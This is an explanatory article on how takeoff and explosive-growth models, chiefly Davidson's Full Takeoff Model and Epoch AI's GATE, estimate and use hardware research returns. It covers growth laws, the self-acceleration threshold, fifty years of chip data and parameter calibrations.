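# Hardware research returns in AI takeoff and explosive-growth models

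## What hardware research returns are and why takeoff models need them

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from doing a modest share of human mental work to doing all of it. Economists and AI researchers have modeled how long that period would last and how fast the world economy would grow during it. Many of these models contain a feedback loop that runs through computer chips, and the strength of the loop depends on a parameter called hardware research returns, or r. This is the number of times that computation per dollar doubles, in the long run, for each doubling of chip research effort. With an r of 2, doubling the research effort eventually yields chips that provide four times as much computation per dollar.

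Better chips let the same budget run more copies of an AI system or train a more capable one. Once AI systems can do part of the work of chip research, they speed up the research that produces better chips, which creates a feedback loop. A mild version already exists. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that better chips power better chip-design tools, and that AI already helps to design chips. According to Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and Hans Moravec around 2000 wrote down equations in which AI labour speeds up Moore's law, the long trend of improvement in chips. Takeoff models go further by trying to quantify the loop with measured values.

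### Chips, effective compute and takeoff speed

Two models will come up often. Tom Davidson built the Full Takeoff Model in 2023 for the funder then called Open Philanthropy. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out three production functions, one each for hardware research, software research, and ordinary goods and services. The research group Epoch AI followed in 2025 with GATE, a model of how AI automation would affect the world economy.

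Both track hardware efficiency, H, the amount of computation that a dollar of chips buys. Computation is measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. *GATE* (Epoch AI, 2025) uses the Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, as its benchmark. The chip performs about 10^15 FLOP per second and costs about $30,000, which comes to roughly 10^18 FLOP per year for each dollar. Davidson usually counts FLOP per dollar over the life of the chip. The two units differ by a constant factor, so the choice between them doesn't affect growth rates or r.

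Chips are only part of what makes AI more capable. Better algorithms get more out of each operation, and developers can simply buy more chips. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, combines the three in a quantity called effective compute:

effective compute in the largest training run = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Because the three factors multiply, their growth rates add. Davidson defines takeoff speed as the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them, with tasks weighted by what people earned doing them in 2020. Davidson's best guess was that training AI for all the tasks takes about four orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more effective compute than training AI for 20% of them, though anything from one to eight seemed plausible. If chip efficiency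 doubles every three years, it adds about 0.1 orders of magnitude a year, and if it doubles every nine months, it adds about 0.4. Chip efficiency alone would therefore close a gap of four orders of magnitude in about 40 years at the slower rate and 10 at the faster one.

A takeoff model needs an equation that connects research effort to hardware progress, so that it can estimate how progress changes when research spending triples or AI systems start doing the research. Extending the past trend in chip prices can't provide that estimate because it leaves research out. Ajeya Cotra's earlier Bio Anchors forecast used this kind of trend, with computation per dollar doubling every two and a half years.

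### The law of motion

The usual choice is a semi-endogenous growth model, in which progress comes from research and each further gain needs more research than the last. The economist Charles Jones introduced the form in 1995 for the productivity of whole economies, and later authors fitted it to single technologies. For chips, *GATE* has:

growth rate of H = θ · H^(−φ) · I^λ

- H is hardware efficiency, and its growth rate is the proportional increase per year.
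- I is research input per year, which GATE measures in dollars.
- θ (theta) is a scaling constant. It sets how fast progress runs at a given starting point and has no effect on r.
- λ (lambda) gives the immediate response to more effort. At λ = 1, twice the research this year means twice the growth this year. At λ = 0.5, twice the research raises growth by only √2, or about 41%. Economists call this "stepping on toes", since researchers who work at the same time duplicate one another and find it hard to coordinate.
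- φ (phi) gives the rate at which progress gets harder. At φ = 0.5, each doubling of H cuts the growth rate by a factor of √2 for the same effort. The usual name is "fishing out": the easy ideas go first.

When research input I grows at a steady rate, the rise in I raises the growth rate of H, while the rise in H lowers it. The two effects cancel when φ times the growth rate of H equals λ times the growth rate of I, so H grows r = λ/φ times as fast as research input. Growth returns to this rate after a deviation, because H^(−φ) shrinks faster when H grows too quickly, which slows growth, and shrinks more slowly when H grows too slowly, which lets growth pick up.

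Suppose λ = 1 and φ = 0.5, so that r = 2, and θ is set so that H initially grows 20% a year. Research input I grows 10% a year. After about seven years, I has doubled and H has doubled twice, to four times its initial value. In the growth law, I now contributes a factor of 2 and H^(−0.5) contributes a factor of 1/2, so H still grows 20% a year. If research input had stayed flat, H would have taken ten years to quadruple, and its growth would have fallen to 10% a year by then.

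A high r is therefore compatible with the finding that ideas are getting harder to find. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that steady progress in traditional industries, including semiconductors, has required ever more research effort. In the notation above, this means φ is greater than zero. But r depends on how large φ is relative to λ, which this evidence doesn't settle.

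### Cumulative research input and the lag

There is a second way to state the same law, and Davidson mostly uses it. Multiply both sides by H^φ and add up over time, starting from a point when H was negligible:

H^φ = φ · θ · (the sum of I^λ over all past years)

When λ = 1, the sum is cumulative research input, meaning all the research effort put into chips up to that date. Each doubling of this total doubles H^φ, so H doubles 1/φ times, which equals r when λ = 1. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* similarly states that output doubles r times each time cumulative inputs double. When λ is below 1, each year's effort enters the sum as I^λ, which Davidson calls effective input. Under steady growth, the rule still holds for cumulative input, with r = λ/φ, because yearly and cumulative input then grow at the same rate.

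In the cumulative form, each doubling of H requires 2^(1/r) times as much research as the doubling before it. That is 41% more if r = 2 and 14% more if r = 5.2, which is Davidson's estimate from past progress in chips.

When yearly research spending starts growing faster, the cumulative total responds slowly. Suppose spending has grown 5% a year for decades. The cumulative total then equals 20 years of spending at today's level (1 divided by 0.05), and it also grows 5% a year. If the growth of yearly spending jumps to 17%, then after five years yearly spending is 2.3 times its old level, but the total has risen only from 20 to about 28, and its growth rate is a little over 8%. Davidson found that in this case cumulative growth passes 10% only after about eight years. Chips improve slowly in the meantime, however high r is. A lower λ makes the lag longer.

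If yearly spending instead doubles overnight, growth in the cumulative total jumps from 5% to 10% at once. Davidson worried that the Full Takeoff Model was too conservative here because it lets human spending respond to the promise of AI only through faster growth, not through a one-time jump. AI labour could increase effort faster than human hiring does. In the model, automating half of all research tasks at least doubles the research done per year, because people can then focus on the remaining half.

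### When chip research speeds itself up

Now suppose AI does all chip research, and that society spends a constant amount on chips to run it. Twice the hardware efficiency then buys twice the AI labour, so research input rises in proportion to H. Write I = k · H, with k constant, and substitute:

growth rate of H = θ · k^λ · H^(λ−φ)

If λ is larger than φ, the exponent is positive and the growth rate of H rises as chips improve. If the two are equal, H grows at a constant rate. If λ is smaller, H keeps growing, but at a falling rate. Growth therefore speeds up when r = λ/φ is greater than 1, so r = 1 is the self-acceleration threshold. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* has the same derivation for algorithms, with a fixed stock of compute in place of fixed chip spending.

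In the r = 2 example (λ = 1, φ = 0.5), each doubling of H raises the growth rate by 41%, so each doubling takes about 71% as long as the last. If the first takes three years, the next takes a little over two, and infinitely many doublings take about ten years in total. H then becomes infinite in the equation, which Ord doubts anyone in the field expects to happen. Ord also shows that a curve can reach infinity in a finite time only if the time for one trip around the loop shrinks towards zero. Chips seem unlikely to meet that condition. Chan and colleagues note that hardware improvements typically depend on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years, whereas a developer can use better software almost immediately.

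The ratio r determines whether the loop accelerates, and the difference λ − φ determines how quickly. Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and φ = 1.01 for AI software, which gives an r of about 1.4 and makes each doubling take 76% as long as the one before. Dividing both parameters by ten leaves r unchanged, but each doubling then takes 97% as long as the one before.

The threshold of 1 rests on strong assumptions, and relaxing them can raise or lower it. The most important assumption is full automation. Cunningham and colleagues give a general rule that progress accelerates if the strengths of all the paths by which a technology feeds back into its own improvement add up to more than 1. In the chip loop, the direct path has strength 1 − φ and the path through AI researchers has strength λ, so the sum exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds φ, as before. But if people or laboratory equipment still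 limit research, so that 1% more computation yields only 0.5% more research, the path through AI researchers has half its strength and r must exceed 2. Davidson's model has a bottleneck of this kind because some research tasks need physical equipment. Davidson's "wild guess" was that unlimited AI labour with no new equipment would speed up hardware research at most about a hundredfold.

Assuming fixed chip spending, by contrast, overstates the required r, because if AI makes the economy richer and some of the money goes into chips, research input rises faster than H. The simple loop also holds software fixed, and software progress would similarly lower the required r. Finally, the derivation assumes that every chip in use is up to date. In *GATE*, better hardware improves only newly bought chips, which slows the hardware loop without changing the threshold, while better software improves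 the whole stock at once.

The simple law also ignores the physical limits of real chips. Because of these limits, r must fall below 1 at some point, and both Davidson and Epoch AI build a ceiling into their models.

### One letter, several meanings

Published values of these parameters are easy to misread because authors use the same letters for different things. In Davidson's report, a *higher* φ means that progress stays easier, and r = 1/(1−φ). In GATE, a higher φ means that progress gets harder faster, and the returns are λ/φ. Davidson's φ equals one minus GATE's. Ord uses r for the exponent in the equation for self-improving AI. This r has the same threshold of 1 as Davidson's, but the two have different values above it. The table converts a single case, λ = 1 and φ = 0.2 in GATE's notation.

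| Work | How fast progress gets harder | Returns, or "r" | Value in this case |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GATE* | φ = 0.2 | λ/φ | 5 |
| Epoch AI, on software | β = 0.2 | λ/β | 5 |
| Chan and colleagues | β = 0.2 | λ/β | 5 |
| *Takeoff speeds report* | 1 − φ, with φ = 0.8 | 1/(1−φ) | 5 |
| Ord | β = 0.2 | 1 + λ − β | 1.8 |

Davidson's formula and GATE's give the same r here only because λ = 1. Davidson leaves λ out of r and applies it to the research input instead. With λ = 0.5 and GATE's φ at 0.1, GATE's formula gives 5 and Davidson's gives 10 for the same law, so anyone who moves a value of r from one model to the other has to check which λ was used with it. From here on, φ has GATE's meaning and r means λ/φ.

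## Davidson's Full Takeoff Model: high returns read from past chip progress

Davidson estimates hardware research returns at 5.2, far above the self-acceleration threshold of 1. The estimate comes from a short calculation on historical chip data, and Davidson used it in a simulation of the whole economy. According to Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, Epoch AI wrote the code and ran the simulations.

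The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out three production functions, which are equations that calculate output from inputs. They cover goods and services, hardware research and software research, and all take the same inputs: physical capital, human labour, effective compute, the level of automation and general productivity. All three have a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) form, in which one number sets how well a surplus of one input makes up for a shortage of another.

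The simulation moves forward in small steps. In each one, according to Open Philanthropy's summary, it calculates the effective compute in the largest training run and converts it into the share of tasks that AI can do. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, 10^32 FLOP with 2020 algorithms is enough for 20% of cognitive tasks, and 10^36 is enough for all of them. The simulation then calculates how far chips and algorithms improve and training budgets grow during the step, which gives the effective compute for the next one.

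### How AI takes over chip research

Davidson explains the hardware part in the *Takeoff speeds report* with a simpler equation than the CES form, known as Cobb–Douglas:

research input per year = K^0.3 · L^(0.7 × (1−f)) · C^(0.7 × f)

- K is the physical capital used in chip research, such as laboratory equipment.
- L is the number of human researchers.
- C is the effective compute that runs AI researchers.
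- f is the share of cognitive research tasks that AI does, from 0 to 1.

When f is 0, people do all the thinking and C drops out of the equation, while at f = 1 AI does all of it and L drops out. The exponent on equipment stays at 0.3 whatever the value of f, because neither people nor AI can replace an experiment on a new material with more thinking. Davidson chose 0.3 after looking at data on research in general, where labour receives between 65% and perhaps 90% of spending.

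AI takes over a task once someone has done a training run large enough to produce AI that can do it, and there is enough computation to replace everyone who does it now. The second condition rarely matters, because the size of training runs nearly always determines when AI takes over a task. The simulation starts with 16 million people in hardware research in 2022, which Davidson thought was 10 to 100 times too many, but for this reason the error has little effect. Davidson also set the training requirements slightly lower for research tasks than for the rest of the economy. By the time AI can automate 20% of tasks in general, it might already have automated 40% of those in chip and software research.

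Under this equation, automation quickly raises the growth rate of research input. Suppose human researchers and equipment both grow 17% a year and effective compute grows 100% a year, Davidson's rough figure for a period of heavy investment. With no automation, research input grows 17% a year. With a quarter of cognitive tasks automated, AI alone adds 0.7 × 0.25 × 100%, or 17.5 percentage points, about as much as the total growth without automation. With every cognitive task automated, research input grows about 75% a year.

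Davidson also gave each AI researcher a one-time advantage of about 60-fold over a human: a factor of 3 from working without sleep or leisure, 2 from better motivation, and 10 from faster thinking. The factor of 10 depends on λ, the response of progress to extra research in the same year. Davidson supposed that AI could think a thousand times as fast as a person. One researcher at that speed gets more done than a thousand working side by side at normal speed, because the thousand duplicate some of one another's work. If λ is ⅔, which Davidson called "roughly" a best guess, the thousand achieve only as much as 100 would without duplication, so the extra speed is worth a factor of 10.

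With full automation, the loop from better chips to more AI researchers speeds itself up if r × (1 − 0.3) is greater than 1, which raises the threshold for r from 1 to about 1.43. An r of 5.2 is well above that, and Davidson concluded that accelerating chip progress would follow "comfortably" unless r had fallen a long way by then. The calculation holds equipment fixed, but it uses the simpler equation, in which more AI labour always helps. In the CES version, a fixed stock of equipment eventually stops research from growing, so chip research can accelerate for a while but then needs new equipment to continue.

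New designs also take time to reach the people who use them. The simulation tracks the existing stock of chips separately from each year's production, and it can add a delay between designing a chip and making it. Because of this lag, Davidson thought self-acceleration was a less important question for chips than for software.

### Accumulated effort and the physical ceiling

The simulation reduces each year's research input to account for duplicated work, then adds it to a running total. Hardware efficiency rises with that total, as in the cumulative form of the law of motion. Human and AI contributions to the input multiply, so if rising budgets double it and automation doubles it again, the year's input is four times as large.

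Davidson models the physical limits of chips by lowering r by the same amount for each tenfold gain in computation per dollar, until r reaches zero at the limit. If chips start six orders of magnitude from the limit and r starts at 2, r will be 1 after three orders of magnitude of improvement.

Davidson found that the ceiling had little effect on the results as long as it was at least 10^25 FLOP per dollar. The H100 provides roughly 10^18, so a ceiling of 10^25 is about seven orders of magnitude away, and each order of magnitude lowers r by about 0.74. Chips would have to become around 100,000 times better before r fell from 5.2 to the threshold of 1.43. Takeoff in Davidson's best guess needs only a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute, and better algorithms and bigger budgets supply much of that. Returns in the model therefore diminish more and more steeply, but mostly after takeoff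 is over.

Davidson's second reason for letting r fall was that returns to chip research are unusually high. The average for research across the economy is only about ⅓, so it would be reasonable to expect returns to chip research to fall towards that average.

### Fifty years of chip data

To estimate r, Davidson measured research effort by inflation-adjusted spending on semiconductor research and chip quality by FLOP per dollar. Economists had compiled the spending data for an earlier study of research productivity. For the FLOP per dollar of chips in general, Davidson read off values for 1970, 2008 and 2018 from Cotra's Bio Anchors report. For graphics processors (GPUs), which do most AI work, the data came from Epoch AI.

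The calculation is a single division. Over each period, r is the growth rate of FLOP per dollar divided by the growth rate of cumulative research input. The *Takeoff speeds report* has four versions:

| Period | r | Growth of FLOP per dollar | Growth of cumulative research input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2008 | 7.1 | 61% | 8.5% |
| 2008–2018 | 4.3 | 23% | 5.4% |
| 1970–2018 | 6.7 | 53% | 7.9% |
| 2006–2022, GPUs only | 5.2 | 28% | 5.4% |

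These growth rates compound continuously. At 28%, FLOP per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.32 each year and doubles in two and a half years. At 61%, it doubles in a little over one year.

Davidson wanted the current value of r and chose the GPU figure as the median estimate. The GPU figure covers the most recent years and the most relevant chips, and it lies between the other recent estimate and the long-run ones. Davidson said r could be higher if chips return to their older pattern, or lower if returns have worsened since 2018. *GATE* reports Davidson's range as about 4.3 to 7.1, the lowest and highest values in the table.

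That range reflects little besides the choice of period. Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model*, the instructions for the model's code, defines the conservative and aggressive values of a parameter as the 5th and 95th percentiles of its distribution. If 4.3 is the 5th percentile, there is only a 5% chance that r is lower. This seems too confident, given how little cumulative research input grew in the recent periods. Between 2006 and 2022, it doubled only one and a quarter times, while FLOP per dollar for GPUs doubled about six and a half times. A small error in the research data therefore changes r a lot. If cumulative input grew 6.4% a year instead of 5.4%, r would be 4.4, and if it grew 4.4%, r would be 6.4. The estimate for 2008 to 2018 rests on less than one doubling of research input. The period from 1970 to 2008 is much more informative in this respect, with almost five doublings of input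 and 33 of output, but it's the furthest from today's chips.

The division also attributes every improvement in FLOP per dollar to research. Davidson called this a "bold assumption" and also assumed that all growth in chip spending buys more chips rather than better ones. In practice, buyers have probably paid more per chip over time to get better chips. Davidson thought that correcting for this would attribute more of the past growth in computing power to research and make the forecast somewhat faster. The forecast could also be too fast, because some of the fall in cost may have come from larger factories or practice at making chips, and a surge in research spending wouldn't reproduce that part.

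The value of λ doesn't affect the estimate of r, at least while research spending grows at a steady rate. Davidson fitted the data with λ = 1. With λ = ⅔, effective research input would have grown more slowly, so Davidson's r, which leaves λ out, would rise from 5.2 to 7.8. The r used here is Davidson's multiplied by λ, so it stays at 5.2, while φ falls from 0.19 to 0.13. Long-run forecasts are the same in both cases.

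### The "wake-up" in research spending

A high r has dramatic consequences only if research input starts to grow quickly. Before AI does much of the research, that growth has to come from people. Davidson expected it to start suddenly, when governments, militaries and the leaders of large technology companies "wake up" to the value of advanced AI and begin to invest as fast as they can.

Davidson believed that AI well short of full automation could add tens of trillions of dollars a year to world output. At the time, the semiconductor industry earned about $550 billion a year and spent about $70 billion on research. Governments and investors already knew that AI was important, but Davidson argued from their spending that they severely underestimated it. In the simulation, the wake-up happens when AI can readily automate a set share of the economy's tasks. Open Philanthropy's summary gives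 this share as 6% in the main text and 3% in a footnote.

Before the wake-up, human labour and equipment in chip research grow about 4% a year. Afterwards they grow 17%, which doubles them roughly every four years. Davidson had no direct evidence for this rate and looked at other cases of rapid growth in research, described in the *Takeoff speeds report*:

| Research spending | Period | Growth per year |
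|---|---|---|
| US defence | 1950–1962 | 15% |
| US civilian research | 1950–1966 | 17% |
| US space research, from a small base | 1954–1966 | 36% |
| Nvidia, chip designer | 2016–2021 | 19% |
| ASML, maker of chip-making machines | 2016–2021 | 17% |
| TSMC, chip manufacturer | recent years | 4–5% |
| A range of other research fields | historical | 2–10% |

Semiconductor research grew about 10% a year in its early decades. Davidson also noted that scientists changed subject quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the number of papers on the disease rose almost a hundredfold between January and June 2020. Many of these scientists probably contributed less than established experts would have.

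Davidson chose 17%, towards the upper end of most of these cases, because the incentive would be unusually strong. If a company is about to spend $1 trillion on computation for a training run, it's worth spending $500 billion on research that doubles what the money buys. People from finance, physics and materials science could move into the field. Growth below 8% would have surprised Davidson, because ordinary research fields have grown that fast. Growth above 35% would also have been a surprise, because even space research in the 1950s, which started from a small base, didn't grow much faster than that. The 17% is growth in real research effort, so it excludes higher salaries for the same people. It also excludes the work of AI researchers, which the simulation adds separately.

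Multiplying 17% by 5.2 gives growth of 88% a year in FLOP per dollar. At this rate, which is again continuous, chips become about 2.4 times as cost-effective each year, and their cost-effectiveness doubles in a little over nine months. At the time of the report, it was doubling about every three years. If human spending were the only source of growth, chips would take more than ten years to reach the new pace, because cumulative research input responds with a lag.

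Spending on research can't grow faster than the economy forever, so Davidson capped it. In the full report, the cap is 3% of world output, or about $2.5 trillion a year. To get this figure, Davidson supposed that chip revenue would reach $30 trillion and divided it by six, the report's ratio of industry revenue to research spending. Davidson then halved the resulting $5 trillion because the whole world spent only about $2 trillion on research of every kind at the time. The $30 trillion is hard to reconcile with the report's limit of about $10 trillion a year on chip spending. Open Philanthropy's summary uses a lower cap of 1% of world output.

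The difference between the caps has a limited effect because Davidson's best-guess takeoff lasts about five years and would usually be over before either cap applied. If spending starts at $70 billion and grows 17% a year, it reaches the higher cap in about 21 years and the lower one in about 15.

### The case for using the historical record

Davidson sets aside the engineering details of chips and asks how past research effort turned into past progress. This method has much to recommend it. Since 1970 the industry has changed its materials, chip designs and manufacturing methods many times, and at most points engineers could have named a serious obstacle. The historical returns already include the effort spent overcoming those obstacles. A forecast based on today's known obstacles will tend to leave out solutions that nobody has found yet.

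The method also does better than extending a trend line. Growth in FLOP per dollar fell from 61% a year before 2008 to 23% in the following decade. A trend line doesn't explain this drop, but in Davidson's model slower growth in research input should slow progress. With r fixed at 7.1, the fall in input growth from 8.5% to 5.4% would have cut hardware growth to about 38%, which accounts for roughly three-fifths of the slowdown. The model also predicted that chip progress would slow further during the 2020s if nothing changed, because growth in the research total was still slowing. Its forecast is therefore lower than a trend line's until the wake-up.

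The 88% forecast is less extreme than it looks. For 38 years, chips improved by 61% a year while cumulative research input grew by 8.5% a year. Davidson's scenario doubles the growth rate of research input, but progress is less than one and a half times as fast. In the model, each doubling of cumulative research yields less progress than it did in those years, and each doubling of hardware efficiency requires more research than the one before.

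The conclusion that fully automated chip research would speed itself up holds even if Davidson's estimate of 5.2 for r is three times too high. The lowest estimate in the table, 4.3, is still three times the threshold of 1.43.

### Would the same law have worked in the past?

One reviewer of Davidson's draft thought it was close to the best possible analysis of its kind, but doubted how much this kind of analysis could achieve. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, the reviewer compared the project to forecasting the industrial revolution in 1750 without knowing about electricity or aircraft. The model depends on many assumptions about the form of its equations, and the reviewer warned that these "could just be completely off". The reviewer suggested starting the model in 2012 to see how well it predicted the next ten years.

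Davidson's table allows a rough test of this kind for the hardware equation alone. Fitting the law in 2008 would have given an r of 7.1. Given the research that followed, that value predicts a rise in FLOP per dollar of about 46-fold by 2018. The actual rise was about tenfold. The prediction was more than four times too high because r had fallen. Davidson uses a recent value of r, which accounts for the fall so far. The model also allows for a further fall by gradually reducing returns as hardware approaches its physical ceiling, but nobody has shown that it does so at the right speed.

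Davidson made only modest claims for the equation. The *Takeoff speeds report* describes the semi-endogenous model as the best available in the sense that it broadly fits the evidence and has no glaring flaws. It calls the estimates of investment and returns "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". That is a fair description of the 17% but too harsh on the 5.2, which is at least based on measurements of the quantity it estimates.

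The reviewer's other technical objection would make chips more important. Davidson multiplies hardware efficiency by software efficiency, so a tenfold gain in chips is worth the same whatever algorithms people use. The reviewer pointed to experiments on two designs for language models, the older LSTM and the transformer that replaced it. Transformers gained more from extra computation: a tenfold increase for a transformer was worth about as much as a 15-fold increase for an LSTM. If later algorithms continue this pattern, Davidson's formula undervalues better chips. However, the evidence comes from a single change of design, and it concerns how useful the chips are, so it does not change r.

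### Which research counts as chip research?

Davidson's simulation measures input by the semiconductor industry's research spending, starting from about $80 billion in 2022, but he also considered wider and narrower measures. In the long run, chips also depend on progress in electronics, computing and materials science, and research on computing and electronics alone came to about $400 billion a year. Spending on research aimed specifically at AI chips was perhaps a few billion dollars.

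A broad measure of spending leaves less room for growth. Spending of $400 billion could rise only about sixfold before reaching the $2.5 trillion cap, and only about twofold under the lower cap. A narrow measure leaves much more room, and Davidson thought it would probably show faster growth in recent years. He considered the narrow measure more relevant in the short run, when designers can adapt existing manufacturing methods to AI, and the broad one more relevant once the industry needs entirely new technology. The model might therefore underestimate progress at first and overestimate it later.

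The choice also affects r, by more than Davidson's range allows. If research input grew faster than the semiconductor series suggests, each doubling of input achieved less. Nvidia's research spending grew 14% a year from 2005 to 2021. If cumulative input had grown at that rate, the 28% growth in GPU performance per dollar would give an r of only 2. This is an extreme case, because GPUs also improved thanks to manufacturing research at companies such as TSMC, where spending grew much more slowly. A mixture of the two would put r between 2 and 5.2. Even an r of 2 is above the threshold of 1.43, but research input would have to grow 44% a year to produce the 88% growth in Davidson's forecast, well above the rate that Davidson would have found surprising.

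### The limits of current chips

The historical record may be a poor guide if chipmakers are running out of ways to shrink transistors. Davidson didn't investigate how far current technology can go or what might replace it, but he thought it plausible, though not obvious, that doing so would lower the forecast.

The *Takeoff speeds report* gives three replies. First, the equation already makes each doubling of FLOP per dollar more expensive than the last, as one would expect of a maturing technology. Second, r falls as hardware approaches the physical ceiling, which slows progress further. Third, a new technology could improve faster than the old one, so the end of the current approach needn't mean slower progress.

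The first two replies are weaker than they sound. At an r of 5.2, each doubling needs only 14% more research than the one before. The ceiling applies to computation in general and, as the arithmetic above shows, hardly affects r during takeoff. If silicon chips approach their own limit much sooner, r could fall sharply for years while researchers develop a replacement, and a smooth curve can't represent that drop. The third reply is sound, but a new technology would have to arrive in time. An interruption of five or ten years might average out over several decades, but it could last longer than Davidson's entire best-guess takeoff.

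### A sudden flood of researchers

The historical data come from a period when research input grew slowly. In a takeoff, it could grow a hundredfold in a few years as AI systems join the work, and the effect on hardware progress would depend heavily on λ. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that models of technological development have lacked a parameter for how well researchers can divide up work and recombine the results. A second identical factory doubles the output of goods, but a second research team adds little if it makes the same discovery as the first.

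Davidson's model includes a penalty for parallel research, so it avoids the simplest version of this mistake, but the right value for the penalty is hard to find. As long as spending grows steadily, the data determine only the ratio λ/φ, so a λ of 1, ⅔ or ½ can fit the past equally well if φ changes to match. But if research input suddenly rose a hundredfold, chip progress would at first be 100 times as fast with λ = 1, about 22 times as fast with Davidson's ⅔, and 10 times as fast with ½, even though r is 5.2 in all three cases.

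## Epoch AI's GATE model: the same estimate with a discount for spending

Epoch AI based GATE's hardware returns on Davidson's estimate. It lowered λ to allow for research money that goes to higher salaries rather than more research, but calculated φ from the old λ. As a result, r is 1.82 in the published calibration instead of 5.2.

### From research dollars to computation

Research input in GATE is money, and a single imaginary decision-maker, whom economists call a social planner, decides how much to spend. The planner understands the whole economy and tries to give a typical household the best possible consumption over time. It divides world output among consumption, new chips, chip research, software research and ordinary capital such as factories. Davidson had to assume when the "wake-up" would come and how fast research would grow afterwards, whereas GATE's planner sees automation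 coming and works out how much chip research is worth. In the launch announcement for *GATE*, Epoch AI reports that under the default settings the planner immediately puts 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, into AI development, a result it calls unrealistic.

Research spending, I, raises hardware efficiency through the law of motion from the first section, with one extra factor:

growth rate of H = θ · H^(−φ) · I^λ · Λ(H)

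The factor Λ (capital lambda) starts at 1 and falls to 0 as chips approach a physical limit. Hardware efficiency then determines how much computation the planner gets for each dollar spent on new chips:

yearly change in the chip stock = H × spending on new chips − 0.3 × the chip stock

The chip stock is the computation that all installed chips can do in a year. It loses 30% a year because chips fail. *GATE* bases this rate on the Titan supercomputer's 18,688 GPUs, which lasted about 2.8 years on average. Effective compute is this stock multiplied by software efficiency.

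In the second equation, H multiplies only the spending on new chips, so a better design doesn't improve the chips already in data centres. Doubling software efficiency doubles effective compute immediately, but if H doubles overnight and spending stays the same, the stock approaches twice its old size only as better chips replace the ones that fail. At a failure rate of 30% a year, half of that increase takes 2.3 years.

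GATE slows this down further with an adjustment cost, which represents the difficulty of building chip factories and expanding supply chains quickly. Under the default settings, adding as much computation in one year as already exists costs ten times the normal price. The surcharge depends on the amount of computation added, not the number of chips, so if each chip becomes twice as good, the planner pays as though the industry had to make twice as many. If H doubles when spending is just enough to maintain the stock, yearly additions rise by only 44% at first, and the stock takes nearly five years to get halfway to its new level. This seems too harsh, since a better design may need new equipment but doesn't need twice as many factories.

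The lag matters less when spending grows quickly, because most chips in use are then new. Still, in a review that Epoch AI published, the economist Ben Golub considered the difference between hardware and software upgrades very important for how investment behaves. He didn't know of any earlier economic model that included it, although Davidson's simulation also tracks installed chips separately from new ones.

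### A feedback loop through the whole economy

In the simple loop described earlier, better chips run more AI researchers, so research input rises in proportion to H and the threshold for r is 1. GATE's research equation doesn't include AI researchers, so better chips can raise research input only indirectly. They give the planner more computation, which allows larger training runs. Those runs automate more tasks and raise output, and the planner can put some of the extra output into chip research.

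This changes the meaning of r = 1. As long as research spending grows at a steady rate and chips are far from their physical limit, the growth rate of H settles at r times that rate. Progress then neither speeds up indefinitely nor dies out, whether r is above or below 1. Epoch AI's online documentation nevertheless gives the rule from the simple loop. According to this rule, returns above 1 lead to hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising, and returns below 1 lead to slowing progress even when investment increases. The rule holds only if research spending rises in step with H.

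How fast spending rises depends on how much of the economy AI has automated. Tasks that still need people hold back output. In Epoch AI's example, a third of all tasks suddenly receive unlimited labour, and output rises only 2.25-fold. While some tasks still need people, cheaper chips can't produce a lasting acceleration, whatever the value of r. They help mainly by making larger training runs affordable.

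Once AI can do every task, computation supplies all the labour the economy needs. Doubling both computation and ordinary capital then doubles output, so the economy can keep growing at a steady rate by reinvesting, even if chips never improve again. Any improvement in chips makes each reinvested dollar buy more labour, which raises the growth rate. If software stays fixed and physical limits are far away, GATE's equations therefore imply acceleration for any r above zero. The model also lets users add a resource that nobody can expand, such as land. This raises the threshold to:

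r = μ / (1 − α − μ)

Here α is the weight of ordinary capital in production, 0.35 by default, and μ is the weight of the fixed resource, zero by default. At the largest μ that GATE allows, 0.3, the threshold is about 0.86, well below both 1.82 and 5.2. The choice between those two values mostly affects how expensive computation remains on the way to full automation. GATE is also best suited to that period, since Epoch AI warns that the model probably predicts poorly near full automation and after it.

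GATE measures research in dollars and assumes that a dollar always buys the same amount of chip research. But if AI researchers become a thousand times cheaper, a dollar ought to buy far more. Epoch AI defends measuring research in dollars by arguing that money becomes a more relevant measure than labour as AI replaces people in research. This is a good reason to count dollars, but it doesn't explain why the price of research should stay fixed.

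The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt raised a similar concern in Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, a review based on about three hours of reading. Greenblatt couldn't tell how GATE accounts for AI systems speeding up research as they become faster and more capable, or building chip factories faster than people do. As far as Greenblatt could see, the model made "fatal assumptions" that amounted to ignoring AI that outperforms humans. Greenblatt thought GATE gave a better account than earlier models of how automation earns money that then pays for more factories. But its 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than Greenblatt's median forecast, and Greenblatt couldn't tell which parameters caused the difference.

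### How 5.2 became 1.82

The appendix to *GATE* lists the values for chip research, and the online documentation adds the range for starting growth:

| Parameter | Default | Range |
|---|---|---|
| λ, response to more spending | 0.14 | 0.0625 to 1 |
| φ, how fast progress gets harder | 0.0769 | 0.01 to 1 |
| θ, scaling constant | 0.192 | 0.001 to 1,000 |
| Starting research spending | $100 billion a year | $10 billion to $1 trillion |
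| Starting growth of H | 27.5% a year | one doubling every 2 to 3 years |
| Starting H, in FLOP per year per dollar | 10^18 | 10^17 to 10^19 |
| Highest possible H, in the same unit | 10^23 | 10^21 to 10^25 |

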